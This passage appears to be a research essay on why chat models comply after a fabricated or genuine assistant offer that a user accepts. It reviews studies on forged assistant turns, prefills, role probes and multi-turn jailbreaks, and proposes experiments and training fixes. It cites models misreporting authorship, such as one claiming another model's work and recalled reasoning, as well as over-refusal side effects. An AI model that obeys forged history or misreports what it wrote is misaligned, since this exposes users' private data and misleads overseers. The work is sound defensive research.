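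Direct copying can't explain the library exchange, because the conversation history contains no disclosure to copy. The assistant has only given the opening hours and made an offer. For imitation to be the cause, the model would have to be continuing in the character of an assistant that seems relaxed about loan records.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's earlier words can have this kind of indirect influence. Armstrong asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the model's first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes" to the second question. The first answer influenced the second, even though the two conversations differed in only one token. For some pairs, a "yes" made another "yes" less likely, so the models weren't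 just repeating a word.

The effect also had a common source within each model. When Armstrong removed a single direction from the hidden states (one particular combination of their numbers), at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Nobody has tested whether offers work through the same direction. The first answer was always in an assistant turn, so it is also unclear from this design whether the same answer from a user would have mattered as much.

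### Who the model takes to be speaking

In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) tested one image-generating model. Based on these tests, they conjectured that safety training teaches models to scrutinise users' requests but not messages labelled as the model's own. They called this asymmetric safety alignment.

There is better evidence that models judge the same text differently when it appears to be theirs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions that appeared either in a user message or in the assistant's own turn. The models were often more lenient when the action appeared in the assistant's turn. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. But the bias was strongest when the model had written the text itself, and it often disappeared when another model or a person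 had written it. Models may therefore be less lenient toward a fabricated offer than toward one they actually made.

Telling a model in words who wrote the text made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found that such statements had a larger effect when eight models were given moral dilemmas. The models generally gave more weight to a view described as their own previous answer than to the same view attributed to the user or another AI. A dilemma has no correct answer, so a model may have less reason to ignore what it supposedly said before.

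These studies leave open what makes text count as the assistant's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated this with role probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read each token's role from a model's hidden states.

Ordinary conversations would be poor training material for such a probe, because messages with the user label also sound like users. Ye and colleagues therefore put identical passages of web text under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Since the words were the same, the probe could learn only how the labels change the hidden states. For any new token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role.

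The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They used three versions: one with the correct labels, one with no labels, and one with everything labelled as the user's. The average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role was:

| Text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
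| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The labels made almost no difference. When the reasoning carried the user label, the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2%. The probe had learned from labels alone, so its high readings on unlabelled text mean that text that sounds like reasoning changes the hidden states in much the same way as a reasoning label does. The pattern also held in 200 other conversations on four models. When the researchers put assistant replies under the tool label, the probes still gave the assistant role an average probability of 85% to 98%, depending on the model.

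These models seem to work out who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. A typical fabricated offer has both the assistant's label and the assistant's style, so neither would distinguish it from a genuine one. Even without the assistant's label, an offer that sounds like an assistant might have a similar effect inside a user's message, as the imitation conversations in Wei and colleagues' experiment did. A fabricated turn that sounds nothing like an assistant might have less effect, despite its label.

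A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, although Ye and colleagues found that their probe's readings predicted behaviour. A high reading for the assistant role shows only that the text resembles assistant messages, not that the model represents whether it wrote that text.

### The offer as permission

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that an offer can be evidence that the request is permitted, at least when the rules are vague. A model that relies on this evidence could comply without following a norm about keeping promises or favouring its own words. A note from the library's director should therefore increase compliance at least as much as an offer from the assistant, and the user's "yes, please" should have no further effect.

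### Seven versions of the library chat

An experiment could separate many of these explanations by giving the same model seven versions of the library chat:

| Version | What the history contains | Last message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | Full request |
| Topic only | The assistant gives the opening hours and mentions that the library keeps loan records | Full request |
| Offer, full request | The assistant gives the opening hours and offers to bring up the neighbour's record | Full request |
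| Offer, bare "yes" | The same offer | "Yes, please" |
| Third party's offer | A different assistant makes the offer, then hands over | Full request |
| Withdrawn offer | The assistant makes the offer, then takes it back for a neutral reason | Full request |
| Interrupted offer | The assistant makes the offer, then the user asks about parking and gets an answer | Full request |

The full request would always be the same sentence, such as "Please show me what my neighbour has borrowed this year." Testers would run every version twice, once with a clear rule against disclosure and once with a vague instruction to be careful with patrons' information. The experiment would be factorial, meaning it tests every combination of the things it varies, and would have 14 combinations.

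The histories should be about equally long where possible. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, show how to check whether length matters. They replayed users' messages from finished conversations but replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Performance rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so earlier replies often make little difference. Because this edit also shortened the history, they repeated the word in a smaller sample until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was almost the same as with a single word (0.068 compared with 0.069). For one model, they also reran some conversations without any edits, because a model's answers may vary between runs.

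A stricter control would follow Armstrong in changing as little as possible. Testers could change the offer from "your neighbour's record" to "your own record" and keep the user's full request for the neighbour's loans. The wording of the offer would be almost the same, but the user would be asking for something the assistant hadn't offered.

The third party's offer is the hardest to set up. Chat templates have no role for another assistant, so the offer would have to appear in a user or tool message. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that if the offer sounds like an assistant, the model may process it as its own. On open models, testers could check this with a role probe. Making the third party a human librarian who writes differently would avoid this problem but bring back the problem of apparent authority.

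The number of runs depends on how small a difference testers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two disclosure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many runs:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Testers need about 29 runs of each version to tell 4% from 30%, and about 290 to tell 30% from 20%, a difference that the parking question might cause. They should also spread the runs over many settings, such as a hotel asked about another guest or a school asked about another pupil's marks, because they would learn little about offers in general from a single library chat.

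### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how much compliance pressure each explanation predicts under the vague instruction, compared with the direct request. These predictions are inferred from the explanations because none of the studies above tested accepted offers.

| Version | Turn-taking | Latest message | First words | Imitation | Assistant role | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
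| Topic only | None | None | None | Slight | None | None |
| Offer, full request | High | None | None | High | High | High |
| Offer, bare "yes" | High | High | None | High | High | High |
| Third party's offer | Unclear | None | None | Slight | None | High |
| Withdrawn offer | None | None | None | Slight | Unclear | High |
| Interrupted offer | Reduced | None | None | Reduced | High | High |

The turn-taking explanation makes no clear prediction about the third party's offer because progressivity and commitment predict different results. The assistant-role explanation makes no clear prediction about the withdrawn offer because the model would give special weight to both the offer and the withdrawal.

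The explanation based on the latest message is the easiest to test. It predicts that an offer followed by the full request will raise disclosure no more than the topic alone. If only the bare "yes" raises disclosure, this explanation is probably right. If both endings raise it but "yes" raises it more, the result is ambiguous, because "yes" both avoids the forbidden words and accepts the offer more clearly. Testers could add a version that ends "Yes, please show me what my neighbour has borrowed this year." If this raises disclosure as much as the bare "yes", acceptance probably matters more than avoiding the forbidden words.

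The withdrawn offer separates the effect of turn-taking from that of permission. Taking an offer back for a neutral reason cancels any obligation to deliver without indicating whether disclosure is allowed. The reason must no longer apply when the user asks, or the model could refuse because of it. The clear rule against disclosure is another test because it should nearly eliminate the effect of permission. If the model still disclosed in 30 of 100 runs, the result would be hard to explain by permission alone.

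Imitation is harder to distinguish from turn-taking. Both predict that an offer will raise disclosure and that unrelated talk will weaken its effect. Their predictions differ more clearly when the offer is declined. Turn-taking then predicts little or no compliance pressure, while imitation predicts some because the assistant has still seemed willing to disclose. An eighth version with a declined offer would therefore be well worth the extra runs.

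Shallow alignment predicts no differences in the table because it doesn't explain why a history would change the first word. Testers would need to test it separately, on models that accept prefills. They could start every reply with the same few words, such as "Here is the record", and let the model continue. If safety tuning affects only the opening, the differences in disclosure between histories should nearly disappear. If disclosure is still more common after an offer, the history must also influence the rest of the reply.

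### Several causes at once

Most of these explanations are compatible. Shallow alignment could amplify any of the others by turning a small change in the first word into a complete disclosure. A bare "yes" could avoid triggering a refusal while the offer supplies the reason to comply. If the model gives special weight to the assistant's words, an offer would also be stronger evidence of permission.

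If the assistant in the training examples delivers almost everything it offers, and almost everything it offers is allowed, a model may learn both turn-taking and permission from the same examples. Only unusual cases, such as withdrawn offers, can show which of the two makes it comply.

The experiment could still show how much each cause contributes. Suppose that, under the vague instruction, the model discloses the record in 3% of runs after the topic alone, 15% after the offer and full request, and 10% after the withdrawn offer. With these invented numbers, the offer raises the log-odds of disclosure by about 1.74, and about 1.28 of that remains after the withdrawal. Nearly three-quarters of the effect would then remain even though the withdrawal had cancelled any duty to deliver, so turn-taking could explain at most about a quarter of it.

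## Can a model tell that it did not make the offer?

If a patron falsely claims "you offered to show me my neighbour's loans", a librarian can deny it because they remember the conversation. A chat model has only the text in its context, and in a fabricated history that text contains the offer.

Human memory is an imperfect standard too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot replies and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of these swaps, and some even praised the reply they had rejected. However, they had only just read both replies and had little reason to care which was better. A librarian would probably remember more clearly whether they had offered to break a privacy rule.

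Wu also told 15 models that they had chosen a reply they had actually rejected, while their real choice was still in the conversation. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. Some seem to have rejected it by checking it against the reasons they had written. When its earlier message contained only a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases instead of 1.5%. Rereading doesn't help a model detect a fabricated offer, because the conversation history shows the model making it. The model would have to notice something wrong with the offer itself.

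### A false answer and a final question

Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice that they did not write a message attributed to them, using questions with no stakes. A model that backs away from a harmful message may be reacting to the harm rather than to the fact that it didn't write the message, so they needed text that a model would have no moral reason to reject. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 either-or questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences.

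In the fabricated-turn version, the researchers counted resistance if the model's final answer moved away from the false one they had inserted, usually back to its normal choice. They counted detection if the model, when asked afterwards, said that someone had inserted some of its earlier text. For Opus 4.5, the results were:

| | Moves away from the false answer | Keeps the false answer |
|---|---|---|
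| Says that the text was inserted | about 5% | 4% |
| Accepts the text as its own | 28% | about 63% |

Wang and colleagues report the 28% and the 4%, and the other two figures follow from their overall detection rate of 9%. Opus 4.5 still accepted the false answer as its own in about five of every six cases in which it resisted. It never disowned a genuine answer in this test, so it wasn't just guessing. The forgeries were also good, because Opus 4.5 had written them itself, on instruction, in a separate conversation.

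The 5% is hard to interpret because the researchers asked about inserted text only after the model had given its final answer. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had inserted an earlier turn, about half the time it mentioned a contradiction between its answers. Resistance may therefore have helped it detect the forgery, rather than the reverse. Testers could avoid this problem by asking about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation, before the model gives its final answer.

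The 9% is also a low estimate of what the model can do. The researchers had asked for an immediate answer without reasoning. To compare different ways of asking, they used balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a model that guesses:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(disowns | inserted) + P(accepts | genuine)]

For fabricated turns, balanced accuracy rose from near 50% to between 69% and 72% when Opus 4.5 could reason first or received a detailed description of how people insert text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of forgeries caught and the share of genuine turns accepted, so at 69% the model caught at least 38% of the forgeries. But the model was told what to look for in these tests, which wouldn't happen when a user just says "yes, please".

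In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, without hinting at the change. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. One conversation was about a Holocaust denier, and the inserted message was an apology for not recognising LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but ignored the message when it only had to continue the conversation.

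The direct questions in that experiment test something slightly different from self-recognition, because the conversations came from existing datasets and the tested models hadn't written the original messages either. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced messages from original ones. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced message as more suspicious about 80% of the time. This shows that it can spot a message that doesn't fit the others, which wouldn't help much with a short history that contains only one assistant message.

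### Style and preference

Detection and resistance depend on different features of the inserted text. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without changing the arguments, and compared insertions that opposed the model's usual preference with others that supported it. They estimated these effects on Opus 4.5:

| | Effect on the odds of detection | Effect on the odds of resistance |
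|---|---|---|
| Another model's style | 4.7 times as high | Little or none |
| The opposite preference | 1.7 times as high | 32 times as high |

These estimates combine fabricated turns with prefills and tampered reasoning. The detection pattern also didn't hold on Gemini 3 Flash, where the opposite preference made detection more likely and style had no measurable effect. But a separate result for fabricated turns suggests that style matters, since detection fell from 9% to 0% when the forger had five of Opus 4.5's normal answers to imitate. This is consistent with the evidence from role probes that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

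If offers work the same way, a model would fail to detect most fabricated offers written in the assistant's usual style. The library assistant might still refuse, but it would do so because disclosing loan records goes against its usual behaviour.

Its refusal might then sound like a change of mind. Opus 4.5 resisted a fabricated turn in 210 final answers. In 53% of them, it gave its usual preference without comment. In about 22%, it openly corrected the earlier answer, typically as if that answer had been its own. For example, after a fabricated answer in favour of open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

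The same thing happened with more serious questions, about ethics and how an AI should behave. One fabricated answer was that it is immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this and blamed itself for "overthinking it to an absurd degree". It almost never disowned the inserted text in its replies to these questions.

Whether a model can tell that it did not make the offer affects how testers should read a refusal like "I shouldn't have offered that", which the turn-taking hypothesis predicts. Such a refusal would also suggest that the model had accepted the forged offer as its own.

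### Words inserted into a reply

Other researchers have studied prefills, in which the model writes part of the suspect message itself. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten open models harmful requests and forced each reply to start by complying. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the replies.

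That doesn't mean that they recognised the other three-quarters as forced, because a model may also disown replies that nobody interfered with. The researchers therefore calculated a recognition gap:

recognition gap = P(claims reply | no prefill) − P(claims reply | prefill)

The largest gap was on Qwen3-14B, which claimed about 87% of its normal replies and 13% of the prefilled ones. On models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the gap was small or negative. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B almost always said no, with or without a prefill. It would call a reply an accident but deny that anyone had interfered with it.

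The models may mostly have been reacting to the harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction in the hidden states most closely tied to refusal, the recognition gap nearly disappeared on all six models they analysed. This isn't conclusive, because removing a random direction also shrank the gap on some models. But the Qwen models also showed almost no gap when the prefill was harmless, so their "I didn't mean to say that" seems to be closer to an objection to the content than to a report about who wrote it. The two Gemma models tested this way did keep a gap with harmless prefills, so they must have been responding to something other than harmful content.

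*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, gives better evidence of a real check on authorship. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant the word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's hidden states while it processed the original sentence. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word didn't have this effect.

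Lindsey calls the forced word a prefill, but it was the whole reply, so the text looked the same as a conversation with a very short fabricated turn. The experiment shows how a model without a separate record of its own messages can still check them. As it reads a conversation, the model computes what is likely to come next at every point, including where an assistant message begins, and it can compare the message with that expectation. An offer to reveal a neighbour's loans, straight after a question about opening hours, might fail this comparison, but a more natural forged offer might pass. Lindsey also found this kind of introspection "highly unreliable", and a random word is unusually easy to detect.

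Models can also process their own text differently without being able to say so. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models, but not the base models they tested, predict the next token more confidently when reading their own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. Chat models seem to rely on a different internal mechanism when they report a prefill in words.

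Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found a similar split after replacing every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing. All 19 became less certain about what came next, though odd text would make prediction harder regardless of who wrote it. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies said that a word had been substituted. Some models instead invented an innocent explanation. One apologised for the slip when it found "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week.

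### Refusing without recognising

A model can reject the content of a fabricated turn without recognising that the turn is fabricated, as Opus 4.5 did in 28% of cases in the preference test. Similarly, the library assistant can refuse to honour an offer it believes it made, because the privacy rule forbids disclosure whoever made the offer.

A model that recognises a forged offer won't necessarily refuse to act on it, either. In 4% of cases, Opus 4.5 kept the false answer and then said that someone had inserted it. It may have realised this only when asked, and it had little reason to object to a harmless preference. But even a model that recognises a forged offer immediately might take it as a sign that the library allows the disclosure.

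Recognising that it did not make an offer could still reduce the pressure on a model to comply. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its answer about as often when it could see the earlier one (33.2%) as when it could not (31.3%). If accepted offers work in the same way, a model that recognised an offer as forged might be less likely to honour it. Nobody appears to have tested this with offers.

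### The cost of disowning genuine messages

A model can also wrongly deny writing its own work. Wang and colleagues showed models complete attempts to fix software bugs and asked the models whether they had written each one. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. When the question listed signs of inserted text, however, Opus's balanced accuracy was 86.3%, so it must have recognized at least about 73% of its own work. Some models made the opposite mistake and were more likely to claim an attempt if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said that it remembered "the whole thinking process".

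Even a small error rate would matter in a library, because most offers are genuine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly disowned 4% of its own earlier answers in the preference test. Suppose a library assistant disowns 4% of genuine offers and 40% of forged ones, and that one accepted offer in 1,000 is forged (the 40% and the one in 1,000 are invented). Out of 100,000 accepted offers, it would disown 40 of the 100 forged ones and 3,996 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so about 99% of the offers it disowned would be genuine. It would tell patrons who had accepted an offer to renew their books that nobody had made it. Training models to disown offers would have to keep false alarms far below 4%.

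Warnings have a similar drawback. When researchers warned Opus 4.5 in a system message that some of its messages might be inserted, both detection and resistance rose considerably. But the rate of recorded resistance also rose, from 1% to 12%, when nobody had tampered with the earlier turn. An assistant this wary might also abandon a genuine refusal if a user insisted that someone else had written it.

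A model should sometimes honour an offer it didn't write. If a library's developer writes an opening greeting that offers to renew books, and a patron accepts, the assistant should renew them even though it never made the offer.

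## What would training data and safety tuning need to change?

A model usually can't tell whether it made an offer itself, so training has to teach it to judge what the offer would give away, whoever made it. No published study appears to have trained a model on offers that the user has accepted but the model should withdraw, so the changes to training data described here are proposals. Researchers have tested related changes to safety tuning, but not on accepted offers.

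| Possible cause of compliance pressure | Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| In training conversations, assistants nearly always deliver after a "yes" | Add conversations in which the assistant withdraws an offer | None |
| Assistants add offers automatically | Make fewer closing offers | None |
| Refusals depend too much on the latest message | Judge the next action in the light of the whole conversation | Tests on requests spread over several turns |
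| Safety tuning mostly affects a reply's first words | Train recovery from a bad start | Tests within a single reply |
| Raters favour agreeable replies | Reward justified reversals | One test, within a single reply |

### Offers that the assistant takes back

If a model follows through on an impermissible offer because its training conversations almost never show an assistant backing out of one, the most direct remedy is to add conversations in which the assistant does. The assistant would offer something impermissible, the user would accept, and the assistant would then withdraw the offer.

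Developers would need to keep the bad offer in the part of the conversation that the model reads but isn't trained to produce. If they trained on every assistant message in the example, they would also teach the model to offer people their neighbours' records. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid a similar problem in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by training only on what the model writes after the planted flawed text.

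Withdrawn offers alone might teach the model to break promises, because refusals spread during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked a small Qwen model during safety training, and its probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also explains that a refusal learned on one toxic prompt carries over to others that the model processes in a similar way. A good offer followed by "yes, please" looks very much like a bad offer followed by "yes, please", so each withdrawn offer needs close counterparts:

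| The assistant has offered to show | What the user does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's loans | Accepts | Withdraw the offer |
| The user's own loans | Accepts | Show them |
| The neighbour's loans, at a library that allows this with the neighbour's recorded consent | Accepts | Show them |
| The neighbour's loans | Declines and asks about Sunday hours | Give the hours |
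| The neighbour's loans | Accepts, then explains after the withdrawal that they meant their own | Show the user's own loans |

The consent case should stop the model from refusing whenever a request mentions a neighbour. The last case follows the idea behind *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models become helpful again once a user makes clear that their intention is harmless.

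The data should also include users who keep trying after a refusal. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), several models refused an unsafe request but then gave detailed guidance when the user rephrased it as questions that each looked legitimate. A patron who can't get the neighbour's record might ask which books are on loan to a certain address.

### Fewer closing offers

Developers could also train the assistant to make fewer offers. Its training data would then contain fewer examples of a user accepting an offer and the assistant following through, and an unprompted offer to look up a neighbour's loans would fit less well with the assistant's usual style. Nobody appears to have tested whether either change would reduce compliance pressure.

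Closing offers kept in the training data should be ones the assistant would fulfil. Developers could check this by adding "yes, please" after each offer and seeing whether the model delivers, but compliance pressure could make it deliver something it should refuse. A safer test would be to turn the offer into a direct request in a new conversation and discard the offer if the model refuses.

Removing forbidden offers from the training data would protect users from an assistant's genuine mistakes, but it could make forged offers more persuasive unless the data also contains withdrawn offers. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, assistants made offers 200 times as often in permitted cases as in forbidden ones. Halving the number of offers in both leaves that ratio unchanged, while removing only the forbidden offers makes it infinite. A model trained on the remaining data would have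 no examples of bad offers to count against a forged one.

### A reply for the library assistant

To withdraw an accepted offer in the way people usually refuse, the library assistant could acknowledge the offer, take it back, explain why and propose something else:

> I'm sorry, I shouldn't have offered to show you your neighbour's loans. I can't do that because the library keeps each person's borrowing private. I can bring up your own loans or help you find a book.

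The reply calls the offer a mistake without saying who made the offer. "I shouldn't have offered that" would be false if someone had forged the offer, and "I never offered that" would be false if the offer was genuine, which is much more common.

The assistant should give the real reason. Bea could blame an ad in the paper for missing coffee with Rose, but if the assistant blamed a technical problem, the patron would reasonably try again tomorrow.

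The alternative makes the refusal more useful. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains models that handle images and text to point the user to a safe alternative when they refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) credits a similar shift with making GPT-5 substantially more helpful than OpenAI's earlier o3. But the alternative is also an offer, so the assistant has to be able to fulfil it. Offering to check whether the neighbour has a particular book would repeat the mistake.

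It is less clear how much the assistant should soften its refusal. Softening might help in preference training, since the replies that raters preferred in the study by Cheng and colleagues contained more indirect language, and raters could prefer a friendly disclosure to a blunt refusal. Cheng and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning did not easily remove some forms of social sycophancy, so developers may not be able to train this preference out of the model.

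However, hedging can make a refusal unclear. Kendrick and Torreira found that people sometimes hedge when they accept, too. A patron who reads "I don't think I can" may take it as an invitation to insist. A slow, friendly opening such as "Of course!" is also risky because safety tuning works mostly on the first few words of a reply. The library reply therefore keeps the apology, the reason and the alternative, but refuses in the first sentence. Testers could compare it with a blunter version and a more hedged one by asking readers whether they think the assistant will show the record and how rude each version seems.

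### Judging the action instead of the last message

Rodríguez Salgado suggests that training now ties refusal to the current request, while models treat past actions as a demonstration of how to behave. If so, safety tuning should focus on the action the model is about to take, such as disclosing a neighbour's record.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training of this kind, in which the reward depends on whether the output is safe rather than on what the user seems to intend. Unsafe replies are penalised in proportion to their severity, and safe replies get more reward if they are helpful. On requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, GPT-5 was safer than o3, and its remaining failures were less severe. The method suits accepted offers because a judge can recognise the disclosure even if the user's request was brief. The judge would still need the whole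 conversation, since the neighbour may have consented.

*TAF-MED* (2026) shows the need for such training. In its 4,000 conversations with users who had said they intended to give themselves medical treatment, the models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe.

Better training on single requests may not make a model safe in conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRACE* that two models can have exactly the same loss on single requests while one is safe in every turn of a conversation and the other is unsafe in every turn. To use invented numbers, training might cut disclosure after a direct request from 4% to 0.2% but leave it at 30% after an accepted offer.

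Training on single requests can carry over to conversations, though. Li and colleagues trained five open models on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and an unsafe one. To decide which words of a safe reply to emphasise, they compared the original model with a copy whose internal refusal direction researchers had removed. Each word gets a score r for how much more likely the original model is to produce it, and the method then adds part of the next word's total:

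total for this word = r + 0.5 × total for the next word

Suppose that in "I cannot", "I" scores 0.2 and "cannot" scores 2. The total for "I" is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, so "I" gets much of the credit for the refusal it leads to. The method separately makes unsafe words less likely, along with the words the model might use in their place.

Li and colleagues tested the models on seven kinds of attack that spread a harmful request over several turns. With their method, the attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% for the best competing method on each model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 27.1%, but it was 43.6% when each word got only its own score. Five of the seven competing methods left this model more vulnerable than it was before training.

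Li and colleagues list identical results on all seven attacks for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 27B, which is probably a copying error, so their exact figures need some caution. One kind of attack still succeeded 54% of the time on average. These attacks work gradually, using replies the model really wrote, so they don't show whether the method would work against a fabricated offer.

Developers can instead train on whole conversations. SaFeR-Steer uses conversations of one to ten turns. In its example, the original model handled a request safely in a single turn but gradually gave unsafe help when the user spread it over four, while the trained model kept refusing.

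### Making the history irrelevant

Consistency training targets compliance pressure more directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer a plain request, then trained it to give the same answer when the request came with text designed to get around its safety tuning. In the library example, the plain request would be the direct question about the neighbour's loans, and the model would learn to give the same refusal after a fabricated offer. This pushes p₁ towards p₀, and so compliance pressure towards zero.

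The method reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it can only make existing behaviour consistent, so a model that disclosed records when asked directly would learn to disclose them after an offer too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

The method assumes that the added text should make no difference, but an offer sometimes should. If the library's opening message offers to renew books and the patron replies "yes, please", the model can't interpret the reply without that message. Copying the answer to a direct request would also sound odd, because it would explain that loan records are private without mentioning the offer the patron has just accepted. Developers would have to rewrite these answers so that they withdraw the offer.

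### Recovering from a bad start

Models can change course during a conversation without special training, but they often don't. In TAF-MED, only 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply (about 20%) returned to full safety in the third reply.

Peng and colleagues trained two open models to recover. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers planted a flawed beginning in some of it. For harmful requests, the planted reasoning was unsafe. For harmless ones, it was overcautious. The model had to abandon the planted reasoning in both cases to earn a high reward, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. For DSLlama-8B, the smaller model, the results were:

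| | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies after planted unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness score on harmless prompts that look harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Ordinary training made the model safer but less helpful, while recovery training improved both safety and helpfulness. The model with recovery training still gave safe replies 97.4% of the time when the researchers told it to start again and planted the same reasoning up to three times.

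In separate tests, Peng and colleagues planted flawed reasoning only for harmful requests. As they did this for a larger share of those requests, the model became less helpful with harmless ones. When every harmful request had a planted beginning, the model also failed to learn to start reasoning safely by itself. They settled on planting it for half. The best share for withdrawn offers could be quite different, but these results are a reason to include both matched good offers and plenty of direct requests.

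A later study, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), found a trade-off when it added planted reasoning to a different training method. After a corrupted start, one model's score for recognising risks in its reasoning rose from 62.9 to 75.1, but under ordinary prompts all three safety measures fell on both models tested. *Self-ReSET* (2026) reports that its recovery training made models considerably more likely to end with a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, but this doesn't settle whether such training harms ordinary behaviour.

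A model can also learn to delete what it has just written. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a command that removes a given number of tokens from the text the user sees, and then to continue safely. Attacks that insert unsafe text mid-reply succeeded 68% to 81% of the time before this training and 3% to 7% after.

All these methods teach recovery within a single reply. Once a library patron has read and accepted an offer, the assistant has to withdraw it in words. That may be easier than stopping halfway through a sentence, because the model starts a new message. But a model could learn to abandon its own bad reasoning within a reply and still treat an offer it made in an earlier message as binding.

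### Rewarding a justified reversal

Reinforcement learning won't teach a model to withdraw bad offers if the reward treats every reversal as a failure. Sel and colleagues distinguished between good and bad reversals:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes an unsafe reply and leaves it | −1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues well | +1 |
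| Deletes unsafe text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |

Developers could use similar rewards for offers. Suppose that an accepted offer has a probability q of being impermissible. Keeping it earns 1 if it is permissible and −1 if it isn't. Withdrawing it earns 1 if it is impermissible and −0.5 if it was fine. The expected rewards are:

keep = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

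withdraw = q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.5q − 0.5

Withdrawing is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. In the earlier invented example, about 9% of offers were impermissible when all were genuine and 83% once some people forged them. A model that maximised this reward would keep the offer in the first case and withdraw it in the second. A library that considers disclosure much worse than a broken promise could change the penalty for disclosure from −1 to −5, lowering the threshold to 20%.

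The people or models that assign rewards need to see the rules and the whole conversation. Someone who saw only that the assistant agreed and then refused might reasonably conclude that it had let the user down. Developers could test a reward model by giving it two replies that follow the same offer from the assistant, one withdrawing the offer and one fulfilling it. They could run this test with an offer the rules forbid and again with one the rules allow. The reward model should score the withdrawal higher only when the offer is forbidden.

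The judge may not need to be perfect. When Sel and colleagues replaced a judge that was about 98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate, harmful requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time instead of 1% to 2%. But recognising an unjustified promise may be harder than recognising the toxic or dangerous text in their tests.

### Would narrow examples be enough?

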